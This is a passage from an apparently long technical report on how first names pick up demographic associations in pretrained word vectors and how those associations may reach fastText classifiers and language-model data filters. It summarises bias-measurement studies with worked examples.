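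Larger models have the same difficulty when the name contains no word about the trade. *Hierarchical Classification of Financial Transactions Through Context-Fusion of Transformer-based Embeddings* (2023) sorted card and bank payments into spending categories. From the merchant's name alone, its best model, a neural network that takes context into account, reached F1 scores of only 57% and 59% on the broad categories. An F1 score combines how often a model's labels are right with how many members of each category it finds. The researchers found that some merchant names were just people's names, from which nobody could confidently tell the category.

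Narrower tasks are easier. In *What is in a food store name?*, a BERT model sorted New York food shops into ten classes by name alone, with an F1 score of 71%. All the businesses sold food, so the model didn't have to distinguish between unrelated trades such as jewellery and roofing.

No replication of Shapiro's experiment appears to have been published. Anyone who tries one will need the older licence records, because the city merged more than 500 licence categories into fewer than 100 in May 2024 and now keeps the original categories in separate files, according to the City of Vancouver's *Business licences*. A new version could use hundreds of names per group, matched on how often they occur in the register, and publish the label of every text before and after each swap. Readers could then see whether the original gap between men's and women's names came from gender or from one or two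 unusual names.

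## The associations with names in pretrained word vectors

Unlike Shapiro's classifier, one that starts from pretrained vectors can also pick up associations with names from news stories, encyclopaedia articles and web pages.

### How unlabelled text gives a name its position

Bojanowski and colleagues built their word-vector method on skip-gram, one of two training methods in word2vec, a tool that Google researchers released in 2013. Skip-gram gives each word a vector u, which developers later use, and a vector v, which represents the word when it is a neighbour of another word. To compute the score s(w, c) of a word w with a neighbour c, skip-gram multiplies w's u by c's v number by number and adds up the results.

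For each real neighbour, training also draws a few random words (five in Bojanowski and colleagues' experiments) and treats them as false neighbours. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σₙ log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

where n runs over the random words. It falls when the real neighbour's score rises and the random words' scores fall. Stepping downhill gives

u ← u + η × Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ) vₖ

Here k runs over the real neighbour and the random words, tₖ is 1 for the real neighbour and 0 for the random words, and pₖ is the model's probability that word k is a real neighbour. The classifier corrects a name in nearly the same way, but uses labels instead of neighbouring words.

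If a corpus often mentions Daniel and Michael near "goal" and "midfielder", the vectors for both names move towards the v vectors of those words. The two names end up close together even if no sentence mentions both. Similarly, if writers tend to mention the members of a group in similar contexts, the group's names end up near each other and near other words from those contexts.

A name that occurs only a few times gets few corrections, so its vector stays close to its random starting point. Character pieces help because many of a rare name's pieces also appear in more common words, which have already trained them. Bojanowski and colleagues compared their method with CBOW, word2vec's other training method, which predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. On rare English words, their method's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings after training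 on 1% of Wikipedia, compared with 0.43 for CBOW after training on all of it.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Most studies of these associations use the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. It takes two lists of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and words about family. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each target word t,

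s(t) = average cosine with A − average cosine with B

The result of the test is an effect size:

(average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The table gives an invented example with four names.

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| Sandy | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
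| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The men's names average +0.08 and the women's −0.06, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.073, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The effect size would still be 1.9 if all four values of s were ten times smaller, because it measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how far apart they are.

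To test for significance, the researcher shuffles the names between the two lists, as an auditor can do with name weights. Four names can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, including the real one, so the p-value here is one in six. With so few names, even an effect size near the maximum is weak evidence of an association.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors built from counts of how often words occur near each other in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European-American names were also closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

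### Finding associations without choosing the groups

The association test can only find what the researcher thought to look for. An American researcher might not test for caste, for example. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, therefore wrote an algorithm that gets both the groups of names and the words from the vectors themselves. It has four steps:

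1. Take the first names that US parents gave to at least 1,000 babies between 1938 and 2017, and drop the fifth of them that are hardest to tell from ordinary words, such as May and Virginia.
2. Sort the remaining names into 12 groups with a standard clustering method, which puts names with similar vectors together.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories in the same way. The resulting categories include food, occupations and sports.
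4. Within each category, assign every word to the name group with the closest average vector, and keep the three words most strongly associated with each group.

The strength of an association is the dot product of two differences. The first is the average vector of the group of names minus the average over all groups. The second is the average vector of the three words minus the average of their category. An association is therefore strong only if the words differ from the rest of their category in a similar direction to the one in which the names differ from other names.

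Swinger and colleagues gave the algorithm no information about race, gender or age, but the groups of names it produced differed in all three. In the fastText vectors, one group was 93% female and 64% Hispanic. Two other groups were each at least 90% female and more than 90% white, but their average birth years were 1972 and 1993.

The algorithm searches for the strongest associations, so it would find some even in random data. To account for this, Swinger and colleagues rotated all the name vectors together by a random amount, which keeps the names' positions relative to each other but destroys any real alignment with the words. They then chose the best words again and recorded the new score. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rotations that scored at least as high as the real vectors. Because the algorithm tests up to 768 associations (12 groups in 64 categories),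 they also set the significance threshold so that no more than about 5% of the reported associations would be false.

They then asked US crowd workers to match the words from the 12 strongest categories to the name groups, according to society's stereotypes rather than their own views. Other workers rated how offensive the associations were.

| Vectors | Training text | Significant associations | Crowd chose the same group | Rated offensive |
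|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News, 100 billion words | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | Web pages, 600 billion words | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | Web pages | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The workers chose among about eight groups on average, so random guesses would have matched the algorithm only about 12% of the time. The most offensive associations in the fastText vectors linked one group of names to terrorism, another to sexualised descriptions and domestic work, and a third to racial slurs.

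FastText had the fewest significant associations but the highest share that workers recognised as stereotypes, so the number of associations is a poor guide to how harmful a set of vectors is. Workers rated only about 100 associations per set, so the difference in this share between fastText and word2vec could easily be due to chance, but GloVe's much lower share could not easily be. The raters also knew the names better than most workers did. To qualify, they had to place more than half of 36 names in the right group, and only 37% of workers passed.

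The method can miss groups whose first names are not distinctive. No group of first names captured Asian Americans as a whole, but when Swinger and colleagues ran the algorithm on surnames in the word2vec vectors, it produced a largely Asian group that included names such as Feng and Nakamura. A developer who checks only first names could therefore miss associations with surnames.

### What remains after deleting the names

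Swinger and colleagues also tested whether the associated words could act as proxies for the names. In the word2vec vectors, a mostly female group of names was associated with the occupation "hostess" and the sport term "volleyball", while a mostly male group was associated with "cab driver" and "cornerback". They then checked whether, without the names, the vectors still matched "hostess" with "volleyball" and "cab driver" with "cornerback" rather than the reverse.

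In the fastText vectors, 98% of 1,125 such comparisons matched the predictions based on names, compared with 50% for random directions. Swinger and colleagues conclude that removing names is unlikely to be enough to remove bias from the vectors.

However, the 98% figure overstates how much information remains. The algorithm picked the words because they leaned towards the same names, so some agreement was guaranteed, and a comparison counted even if the preference was slight. Some words also go together because of their meaning, such as "volunteer" and "volunteers". If a developer deletes "Sandy's" from "Sandy's Knitting", the word "Knitting" may lean towards women's names, but it also describes what the shop sells.

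### Do pieces of words weaken the associations?

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, ran Caliskan and colleagues' ten tests on several sets of vectors trained on English Wikipedia. They report significant associations on all ten tests for GloVe but only six for fastText. They suggest that fastText may be less prone to these associations because its vectors depend partly on how words are spelled, and so less on which words occur together.

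The table compares their results for names with those of two other studies. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) tested published vectors in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, while Rai and Awekar (2023) trained their own in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*. A positive number means that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names, or that men's names were closer to career words than women's names.

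| Study | Vectors | Training text | Race of names and pleasantness | Gender of names and career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and Glavaš | GloVe | Wikipedia | 1.16 to 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Lauscher and Glavaš | word2vec (CBOW) | Wikipedia | −0.36 to −0.28, not significant | 1.78 |
| Lauscher and Glavaš | fastText | Wikipedia | −0.18 to −0.09, not significant | 1.83 |
| Karve and colleagues | GloVe | Wikipedia and news | 1.35 | 1.78 |
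| Karve and colleagues | word2vec | Google News | −0.27, not significant | 1.81 |
| Karve and colleagues | fastText | Common Crawl | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Rai and Awekar | word2vec (CBOW) | Wikipedia | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| Rai and Awekar | fastText | Wikipedia | −0.01 | −0.49 |

Lauscher and Glavaš's own results don't fit their suggestion well. CBOW doesn't use pieces of words, but it also showed no significant association between race and pleasantness, so something other than pieces must explain at least part of the difference from GloVe. The link between men's names and careers was also slightly stronger for fastText than for the other two, when it should have been weaker if pieces weakened associations in general.

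That link was also significant in fastText vectors for all seven languages that Lauscher and Glavaš tested, with effect sizes from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian. They used the same English names, such as Paul and Lisa, in every language, so the results may not apply to local names. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, point out that names like Amy are uncommon in Spanish and associated with a higher social class.

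Karve and colleagues' fastText vectors did use pieces of words, and they showed a modest but significant association between race and pleasantness. They were also trained on a web corpus far larger than Wikipedia, so the difference from Lauscher and Glavaš's result could be due to the text.

Rai and Awekar come closest to a fair comparison, because they trained word2vec and fastText on the same copy of Wikipedia. Their figures are averages over seven vector lengths, from 20 to 1,000 numbers. FastText showed much weaker associations between names and pleasantness than word2vec did, but its harmless associations were weaker too. Its effect size was 0.65 for flowers and insects, compared with 1.12 for word2vec, and 0.45 for musical instruments and weapons, compared with 1.52. These fastText vectors may simply have captured less of what words mean. Lauscher and Glavaš's fastText vectors scored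 1.67 and 1.55 on the same two tests.

The studies' results differ even for the same method. For CBOW vectors trained on Wikipedia, Rai and Awekar found a positive association between race and pleasantness, while Lauscher and Glavaš found a slightly negative one. Different settings, different versions of Wikipedia, or chance could explain this. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports that scores on the association test varied considerably between training runs of GloVe on the same text.

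### Rare names can look unpleasant

How often a name occurs also affects its score. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec on tweets and adapted it to each of 214 US metropolitan areas. Where the vectors put Black names closer to unpleasant words, residents tended to show more racial bias on the psychological test that inspired Caliskan and colleagues (correlation 0.23). When the researchers accounted for how often Black names occurred in each area's tweets relative to white names, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

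Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name can therefore end up near negative words even if nobody writes anything negative about the people who have it. Using pieces of words might reduce this effect, because a rare name then gets some of its vectors from pieces it shares with more common words. A lower score for fastText could then mean that it handles rare words better rather than that it has absorbed less prejudice.

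The finding is about differences between areas, so it doesn't rule out that the training text also describes Black people more negatively. The cause may matter little to someone building a classifier, since the classifier starts from the same vectors either way.

### Screening with thousands of words

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2019) tested seven published sets of vectors, including two fastText sets trained with pieces of words. The original association test uses only 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, so Rozado used 3,623 words that earlier researchers labelled positive or negative. For each pair of groups, such as names popular among African-Americans and names popular among white Americans, Rozado drew a line from one group's average vector to the other's and measured whether positive words tended to lie towards one end.

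Most of the seven sets associated the African-American names with negative words, and the result held on average across 16 other word lists. Removing three-quarters of the names at random changed the results very little. Five of the seven sets showed almost no difference between men's and women's names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), which also used a longer list of emotion words, likewise found that European-American names had more positive associations than African-American ones, with no clear difference between men's and women's names.

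These results are consistent with the strong link between men's names and careers, because men's and women's names can be equally close to positive words while one group is closer to "management" and the other to "children". A developer who tests only for pleasantness would miss the association with careers, which is probably more relevant to a business classifier.

Rozado's results give little support to the idea that using pieces of words protects against bias. The patterns of association were similar from one set of vectors to another, with an average correlation of 0.77 across all the groups tested, including age, religion and politics. This average could still hide a difference between fastText and the other methods for names. Rozado also warns that the word lists count both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, so a negative association may reflect reports of people's suffering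 as well as hostility towards them.

### Which published fastText vectors use pieces

Only two of the four sets of vectors on fastText's *English word vectors* page use pieces of words, so the name fastText doesn't mean that a set uses them. Swinger and colleagues used vectors trained on 600 billion words but don't specify whether they chose the version with pieces or the one without, so their results can't show whether pieces matter.

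Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, trained the English vectors with CBOW, not the skip-gram method that Bojanowski and colleagues had extended. In the versions with pieces, a word's final vector is the vector learned for the whole word plus the average of its pieces' vectors. According to fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages*, the vectors for those languages also come from CBOW, but use only pieces exactly five characters long. A short ending such as `la>` therefore has no vector of its own in that set.

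The file format also affects which names get a pretrained vector. Sketch Engine's *Models for download* page offers fastText vectors in a binary format, which contains the pieces, and in a text format. FastText's classifier loads pretrained vectors from the text format, which has one vector for each whole word and none for the pieces. If a name is in the text file, its vector already includes the contribution of its pieces. If the name is missing, the classifier gets no pretrained vector for it, even though the binary file could have supplied one.

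Capitalization also affects a name's associations, because the published English vectors have separate entries for "Sandy" and "sandy". If a developer converts all business names to lower case, the classifier will use the vector for "sandy", which is probably more closely associated with beaches than with women.

### Pieces could also spread an association

Pieces could weaken the associations of some names and strengthen those of others. "Jamel", a name in Caliskan and colleagues' test, shares the pieces `ame`, `mel` and `el>` with "camel" and "caramel". The vectors for these pieces are therefore trained partly on texts about animals and sweets, which have nothing to do with people called Jamel, and this may dilute the name's associations. Bojanowski and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. On analogies such as "A is to B as C is to D", using pieces greatly improved the answers about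 grammar but not those about meaning, which became worse in German.

Other pieces occur mainly in the names of one group. "Keisha" and "Latisha" share six pieces, including `isha>`. Such pieces can pass an association to a much rarer name with the same ending, as `la>` can in a classifier. Without pieces, the rare name's vector would be mostly noise.

The studies above can hardly detect this spread, because they leave out the rarest names. Swinger and colleagues included only names with at least 1,000 births, and van Loon and colleagues dropped names that appeared too rarely in their tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText on the same texts, but measured gender associations with general words for men and women instead of first names.

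Researchers could settle the question by training fastText on the same text with and without pieces, keeping all other settings the same and repeating each run several times. They would need to report results for common and rare names separately, and include flowers and insects to check that the vectors still capture ordinary meanings. None of these studies did so. An auditor with a binary file can run a smaller check by computing vectors for rare names from their pieces alone and measuring how close they are to the words of concern.

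## Whether those associations reach the classifier's decisions

Pretrained vectors can contain a strong association between names and other words without affecting a classifier's decisions. The association matters only if training produces label weights that respond to it. That depends on the task and on whether training can change the vectors.

### Frozen and fine-tuned vectors

Some developers freeze pretrained vectors, so training adjusts only the label rows in table B. Others fine-tune them, so training changes both the vectors and B.

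With frozen vectors, names with similar vectors get similar name weights. Suppose the labelled examples include many shops with the name Maria, whose vector is a, but none with the name Ximena. Suppose also that the vector for "Ximena" is 0.8a + r, where r is a remainder that adds nothing to any label's score (Br = 0). Then

B × (0.8a + r) = 0.8 × Ba

"Ximena" gets 80% of Maria's weight for every label, although no labelled example contains it.

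A classifier can even score names without any names in its labelled examples. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial from a project that maps the meanings of words, trains a linear classifier on a list of positive and negative words such as "easygoing" and "bellicose", using frozen GloVe vectors. The classifier gave the correct sentiment for 95% of the listed words held back for testing. To score a sentence, the tutorial averages the scores of its words:

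| Sentence | Score (above zero is positive) |
|---|---|
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The sentences differ in only one of their four words, so the word scores of "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ by 4 × 2.70 = 10.8, nearly as much as those of "easygoing" (8.7) and "undecided" (−2.8).

Across 153 white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim names, group explained 21% of the variation in scores. The difference between groups was far too large to be due to chance, but most of the variation was between names in the same group. Frozen vectors can therefore produce arbitrary differences between individuals' scores as well as pass on group associations.

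*Bias in word embeddings* (Papakyriakopoulos et al., 2020) reports a similar effect with German vectors. Its sentiment classifier gave positive scores to German first names and negative scores to foreign ones.

These associations can easily affect sentiment classification, because its labels are almost the same as the pleasant and unpleasant words in the association test. A business classifier would use different associations. If the vector for "knitting" is closer to women's names than to men's, as the results of Swinger and colleagues suggest it might be, a classifier that learns to link "knitting" with "Homecraft" may also give women's names some weight for that label. This depends on what else distinguishes craft shops from other businesses in the training data.

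### What fine-tuning changes in fastText

FastText's own classifier always fine-tunes pretrained vectors, since it has no option to freeze them. A developer who wants frozen vectors has to average them separately and train another linear classifier on the averages.

Fine-tuning changes a name's vector only when a labelled example contains the name. A name that occurs only in the pretrained file keeps its original vector, but training changes the label rows that the classifier uses to score it. The table shows where a name's vector comes from in a model that uses only whole words.

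| Training method | Name in the labelled examples | Name only in the pretrained file |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Labelled examples | No vector, so fastText skips the name |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Pretrained text, then labelled examples | Pretrained text |
| Pretrained and frozen | Pretrained text | Pretrained text |

Only a model with a random start inherits nothing from outside its training set.

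Fine-tuning can overwrite or strengthen an inherited association for names in the labelled examples. For example, a name might occur once, in a two-word text whose other word is uninformative. With the settings from the earlier calculation (two labels, a learning rate of 0.5 and a squared distance of 4 between fixed label rows), five passes change the name's weight for the correct label as follows.

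| Inherited weight | Weight after 5 passes |
|---|---|
| −1 (points to the wrong label) | 1.44 |
| 0 | 1.97 |
| +1 (points to the correct label) | 2.52 |

All three names end up associated with the correct label, but the names that started two points apart are still 1.08 points apart, so a single labelled example can reverse an association without fully removing it.

Frozen vectors do make it harder for the classifier to memorise individual names. If the only Ximena in the training data runs a bakery, training cannot move her name's vector towards "Bakery". It can only change the label rows, which all words share. However, freezing the vectors also gives text unrelated to the task more influence on the classifier.

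### The biographies experiment

*Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared classifiers with and without pretrained vectors on the same task. The researchers searched Common Crawl for lines that began with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a registered nurse". After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median length was 72 words.

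The task was to predict a person's occupation from their biography, excluding the opening sentence that stated it. Training used 258,370 biographies, testing used 99,335, and the remainder were used to choose settings.

They trained three classifiers:

- Bag of words: a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on a list showing which words each biography contains. It uses no pretrained vectors.
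- Averaged vectors: a logistic regression on the average of the biography's pretrained fastText vectors, which stay frozen.
- Recurrent network: a neural network that starts from the same fastText vectors, reads the words in order and learns which ones to give more weight.

None of these is exactly a fastText classifier. The bag-of-words model is the closest to one trained from scratch, because it also adds up a separate weight for each word. Unlike fastText, however, both logistic regressions penalise large weights and count a repeated word only once.

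For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the true positive rate gap (women's rate minus men's), then correlated this gap with women's share of the occupation. They repeated the experiment after deleting each person's first name and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies.

| Classifier | Correlation with names and gendered words | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
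| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

All three classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with many women and men better in occupations with many men. The small differences between the classifiers' correlations mean little, because each correlation is based on only 28 occupations. If these were a random sample of occupations, a measured correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.70 and 0.93.

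Pretrained vectors are not needed to produce this pattern. The bag-of-words model learned only from the labelled biographies, yet its correlation was almost the same as those of the other two models. A developer who sees such a pattern in a classifier that uses pretrained vectors therefore can't assume that the vectors caused it.

The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from names, because De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and gendered words together. Pronouns are far more common than any single first name, so a classifier has many more examples to learn their weights from. Removing only first names in one test and only gendered words in another would separate the two effects. Surnames were not removed, so the experiment didn't test their effect.

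De-Arteaga and colleagues report that removing names and gendered words reduced the gender gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, although some occupations still had very large gaps. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) measure the effect on a similar recurrent network with frozen GloVe vectors. Removing the words lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4% and its average gap, ignoring direction, from 9.1 to 7.0 percentage points, so more than three-quarters of the gap remained.

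### What was left in the text

The remaining words still contained information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the stripped biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful words for the network included "women", "husband" and "mother". Many other words had weaker links to gender, and the researchers concluded that deleting them all was not feasible.

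Prost and colleagues found that ordinary words can also mask gender. About 95% of the words in a biography are not specific to one gender, and in an average of GloVe vectors, their random variation largely masked the clear signal from words like "she". A name as short as "Sandy's Gems" has too few ordinary words to mask a gender signal in this way.

### Where the pretrained vectors did make a difference

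De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a swap test, in which they deleted first names from the 99,335 test biographies and replaced each gendered word with its counterpart, such as "he" with "she". The prediction changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 4.6% with the recurrent network and 12.2% with the averaged fastText vectors.

One possible explanation is that a bag-of-words model can give "she" a small weight without affecting any other word, but a classifier with frozen vectors cannot. If the second classifier uses the difference between "mother" and "father" to recognise an occupation, it will probably also respond to the difference between "she" and "he", because the two differences are similar in the vectors. The same would apply to women's and men's names.

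The averaged-vector model may also have had more predictions close to a boundary between two occupations, so any edit would have changed more of them. Swapping words unrelated to gender would have tested this. The edits also deleted first names, so the 12.2% flip rate does not isolate the effect of names or of pronouns.

The recurrent network trained without gendered words provides stronger evidence that pretrained vectors matter. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on biographies that contained "she", it gave the word much more attention than the network trained with gendered words did. They attribute this to the pretrained vectors, which place "she" near words that the network did learn about. Attention only measures how heavily the network weights a word's position in the text, so this doesn't prove that "she" changed the predicted occupation. Still, the same could happen with names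 if they are removed from the training data but left in the texts to be classified.

Prost and colleagues show more directly that vectors can affect decisions. They changed only the frozen vectors, keeping the labels and biographies the same, and the average gap ranged from 6.9 to 11.9 percentage points. The gap was largest with vectors debiased by a standard method.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

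The jewellery-shop example showed how a lower true positive rate can shrink a minority's share of the correctly labelled cases. The theorem by De-Arteaga and colleagues on this follows from a short formula. Let π be women's share of an occupation, W the true positive rate for women and M the rate for men. Women's share of the correctly labelled members is then

πW / (πW + (1 − π)M)

This is smaller than π whenever W is smaller than M.

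In the test biographies, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier correctly labelled 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Correctly labelled as surgeons | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |

A recruiter who searched for surgeons by predicted occupation would therefore miss 66 of the 146 women. The search would multiply the ratio of women to men by 54.5/71, or 0.77. If the people found in each round became the candidates for the next and the rates stayed the same, women's share would be 9.2% after two rounds and 4.4% after five.

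De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the recurrent network. They let the gap depend on women's current share, and also found that the imbalance grew. In practice, new surgeons enter the profession and recruiters find people in other ways, so the simulation is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its speed.

### Whether a test of the vectors predicts the decisions

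If associations in vectors reliably led to biased decisions, a developer could test the vectors before building anything. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined whether they do, using word2vec and fastText vectors. They made many versions of each set, with weaker or stronger associations, by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart. Then they froze each version and trained an application on it.

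For English, the researchers built a hate-speech detector for tweets and a coreference system, which works out whom a word such as "she" refers to. For Spanish, they built only a hate-speech detector. In each case, they compared the score on the Word Embedding Association Test with the difference in the application's performance between groups.

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared associations in word vectors with bias in the systems that use them, and found no correlation that held across its experiments. With word2vec, stronger associations went with larger gender gaps in coreference resolution, but with fastText there was no significant correlation. The paper suggests that fastText is less predictable because it builds vectors from pieces of words, so changing one word's vector also affects other words that share its pieces.

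The choice of vectors still affected the English hate-speech detector's precision, the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision was ten points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of tweets, it was four points lower for tweets about men. The association test would not have predicted this reversal.

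Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought the tests might have failed because they measured the wrong associations. For example, a standard test checks whether words for men are closer to mathematics and words for women are closer to the arts, but this is little help in predicting whether a coreference system tends to treat doctors as men. They took the test words from each application's evaluation data and repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the vectors. The table shows the range of correlations for fastText vectors across three measures of performance.

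| Application and type of gap | Words from the application's data | Standard word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, the association test predicted the gender gap in coreference very well, but none of the correlations for hate speech was statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends quite directly on how close an occupation is to "he" or "she", while a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech.

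Even in coreference, a good result on the association test did not guarantee fair decisions. In the word2vec results, some vectors with no measured association still produced a system that scored about ten points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

The standard lists for race contain European-American and African-American first names, so the last row is the test closest to the question about names. But the gap in that row is between tweets that resemble white and African-American English, and many of those tweets probably contain no first name. The lack of correlation shows that associations with names are a poor predictor of how a classifier treats a dialect, though they might better predict how it treats the names themselves.

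One of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' tests, in Spanish, compared names associated with migrants and non-migrants. Its results did not predict the detector's performance on hate speech against migrants either, but names were rare in the tweets.

To run an association test, a developer has to guess which words stand for the classifier's labels. With a fastText classifier, the developer can avoid guessing by measuring name weights in the trained model, because those weights are computed using the actual label rows.

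### Labels against pretraining in larger models

Researchers have also tested this link in neural networks that represent words in context. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the biographies with the pronouns removed and compared it with a copy that started from random weights. Pretraining raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3%, but the gaps between women's and men's true positive rates followed nearly the same pattern across occupations in both versions, with a correlation of 0.93.

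Weakening the associations in the pretrained model before fine-tuning also had little effect. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

In a regression, the labelled biographies explained far more of the gap between women's and men's true positive rates than the pretrained associations did. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's rates. But when Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the gaps in the pretrained model hardly changed. The content of the biographies probably matters too, since women and men in the same occupation may describe different work.

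Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, largely repeated the experiment with BERT and reached the same main conclusion. They then removed from the biographies 75 words that BERT placed close to "he" or "she". This reduced the gap in every occupation for the pretrained model and left almost none in a model without pretraining. This suggests that pretraining accounts for part of the gap that remains when the labelled texts contain fewer gender clues.

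Steed and colleagues found a much clearer contrast in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They removed every mention of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Jewish", from the labelled comments. The pretrained model's pattern of errors on comments with those terms stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.93 before and after the removal. Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09 and not significant. However, the model without pretraining learned the same bias when the labelled comments included just a few mentions of a term.

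Names missing from a fastText classifier's labelled examples are in a similar position to those identity terms. If the classifier started from pretrained vectors, it can score the names using associations that training on those examples never corrected. The effect could be even stronger in fastText than in RoBERTa, because fine-tuning RoBERTa can change how it processes a missing word, while fastText leaves that word's vector unchanged.

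Some evidence from these models suggests that changes made before fine-tuning can reduce bias afterward. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that when a model was first trained on one task with a method that reduces bias, and then fine-tuned on others, including predicting occupations from biographies, some of the reduction carried over. That method retrains the whole model, whereas Steed and colleagues' intervention removed one kind of association from its word representations.

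In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple prompted language models to do tasks and compared the models' biases before and after. The correlations between the two were at least 0.94 for gender in coreference, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so in this respect it resembles using frozen vectors. This may be why pretrained biases persisted more clearly than in the fine-tuning experiments, although the models and tasks were also different.

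None of these experiments tested personal names in a fastText classifier. An auditor could test them by training two classifiers on the same labelled texts, one starting from pretrained vectors and the other from random values, and comparing the name weights. The auditor should separate names that occur in the labelled texts from names that occur only in the pretrained file. If the weights of the pretrained-only names differ between groups, the pretrained vectors must be part of the cause, because those names don't appear in the labelled texts.

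## FastText filters for language-model training data and the people they remove

Developers of large language models collect far more web text than they want to train on, and many use fastText classifiers to decide what to discard. If a name lowers a page's score, the filter may remove that page, leaving the language model with less text about people with that name.

### How a filter selects text

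To build a filter, a developer collects positive examples, which resemble the text they want, and negative examples, which are often random web pages. The trained classifier estimates the probability that each page belongs to the positive class, and the developer keeps the pages above a cutoff.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training sets, trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. The positive examples came from a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter keeps the 10% of pages with the highest scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still uses this classifier to score pages.

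"Quality" here means resemblance to the positive examples. When *DataComp-LM* used Wikipedia articles as positives instead, language models trained on the selected pages scored 35.7 on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 41.0 for the original examples. The choice of positives probably also affects how the filter treats names. Wikipedia articles mention many people, but explanations of topics such as why the sky is blue rarely do, so a filter trained on explanations may give many names a negative weight.

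*GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combines that classifier with a new one trained on 200,000 positive examples. A language model wrote 190,000 of these, including textbooks and stories. Names that this model often gives its characters could gain a positive weight for that reason alone.

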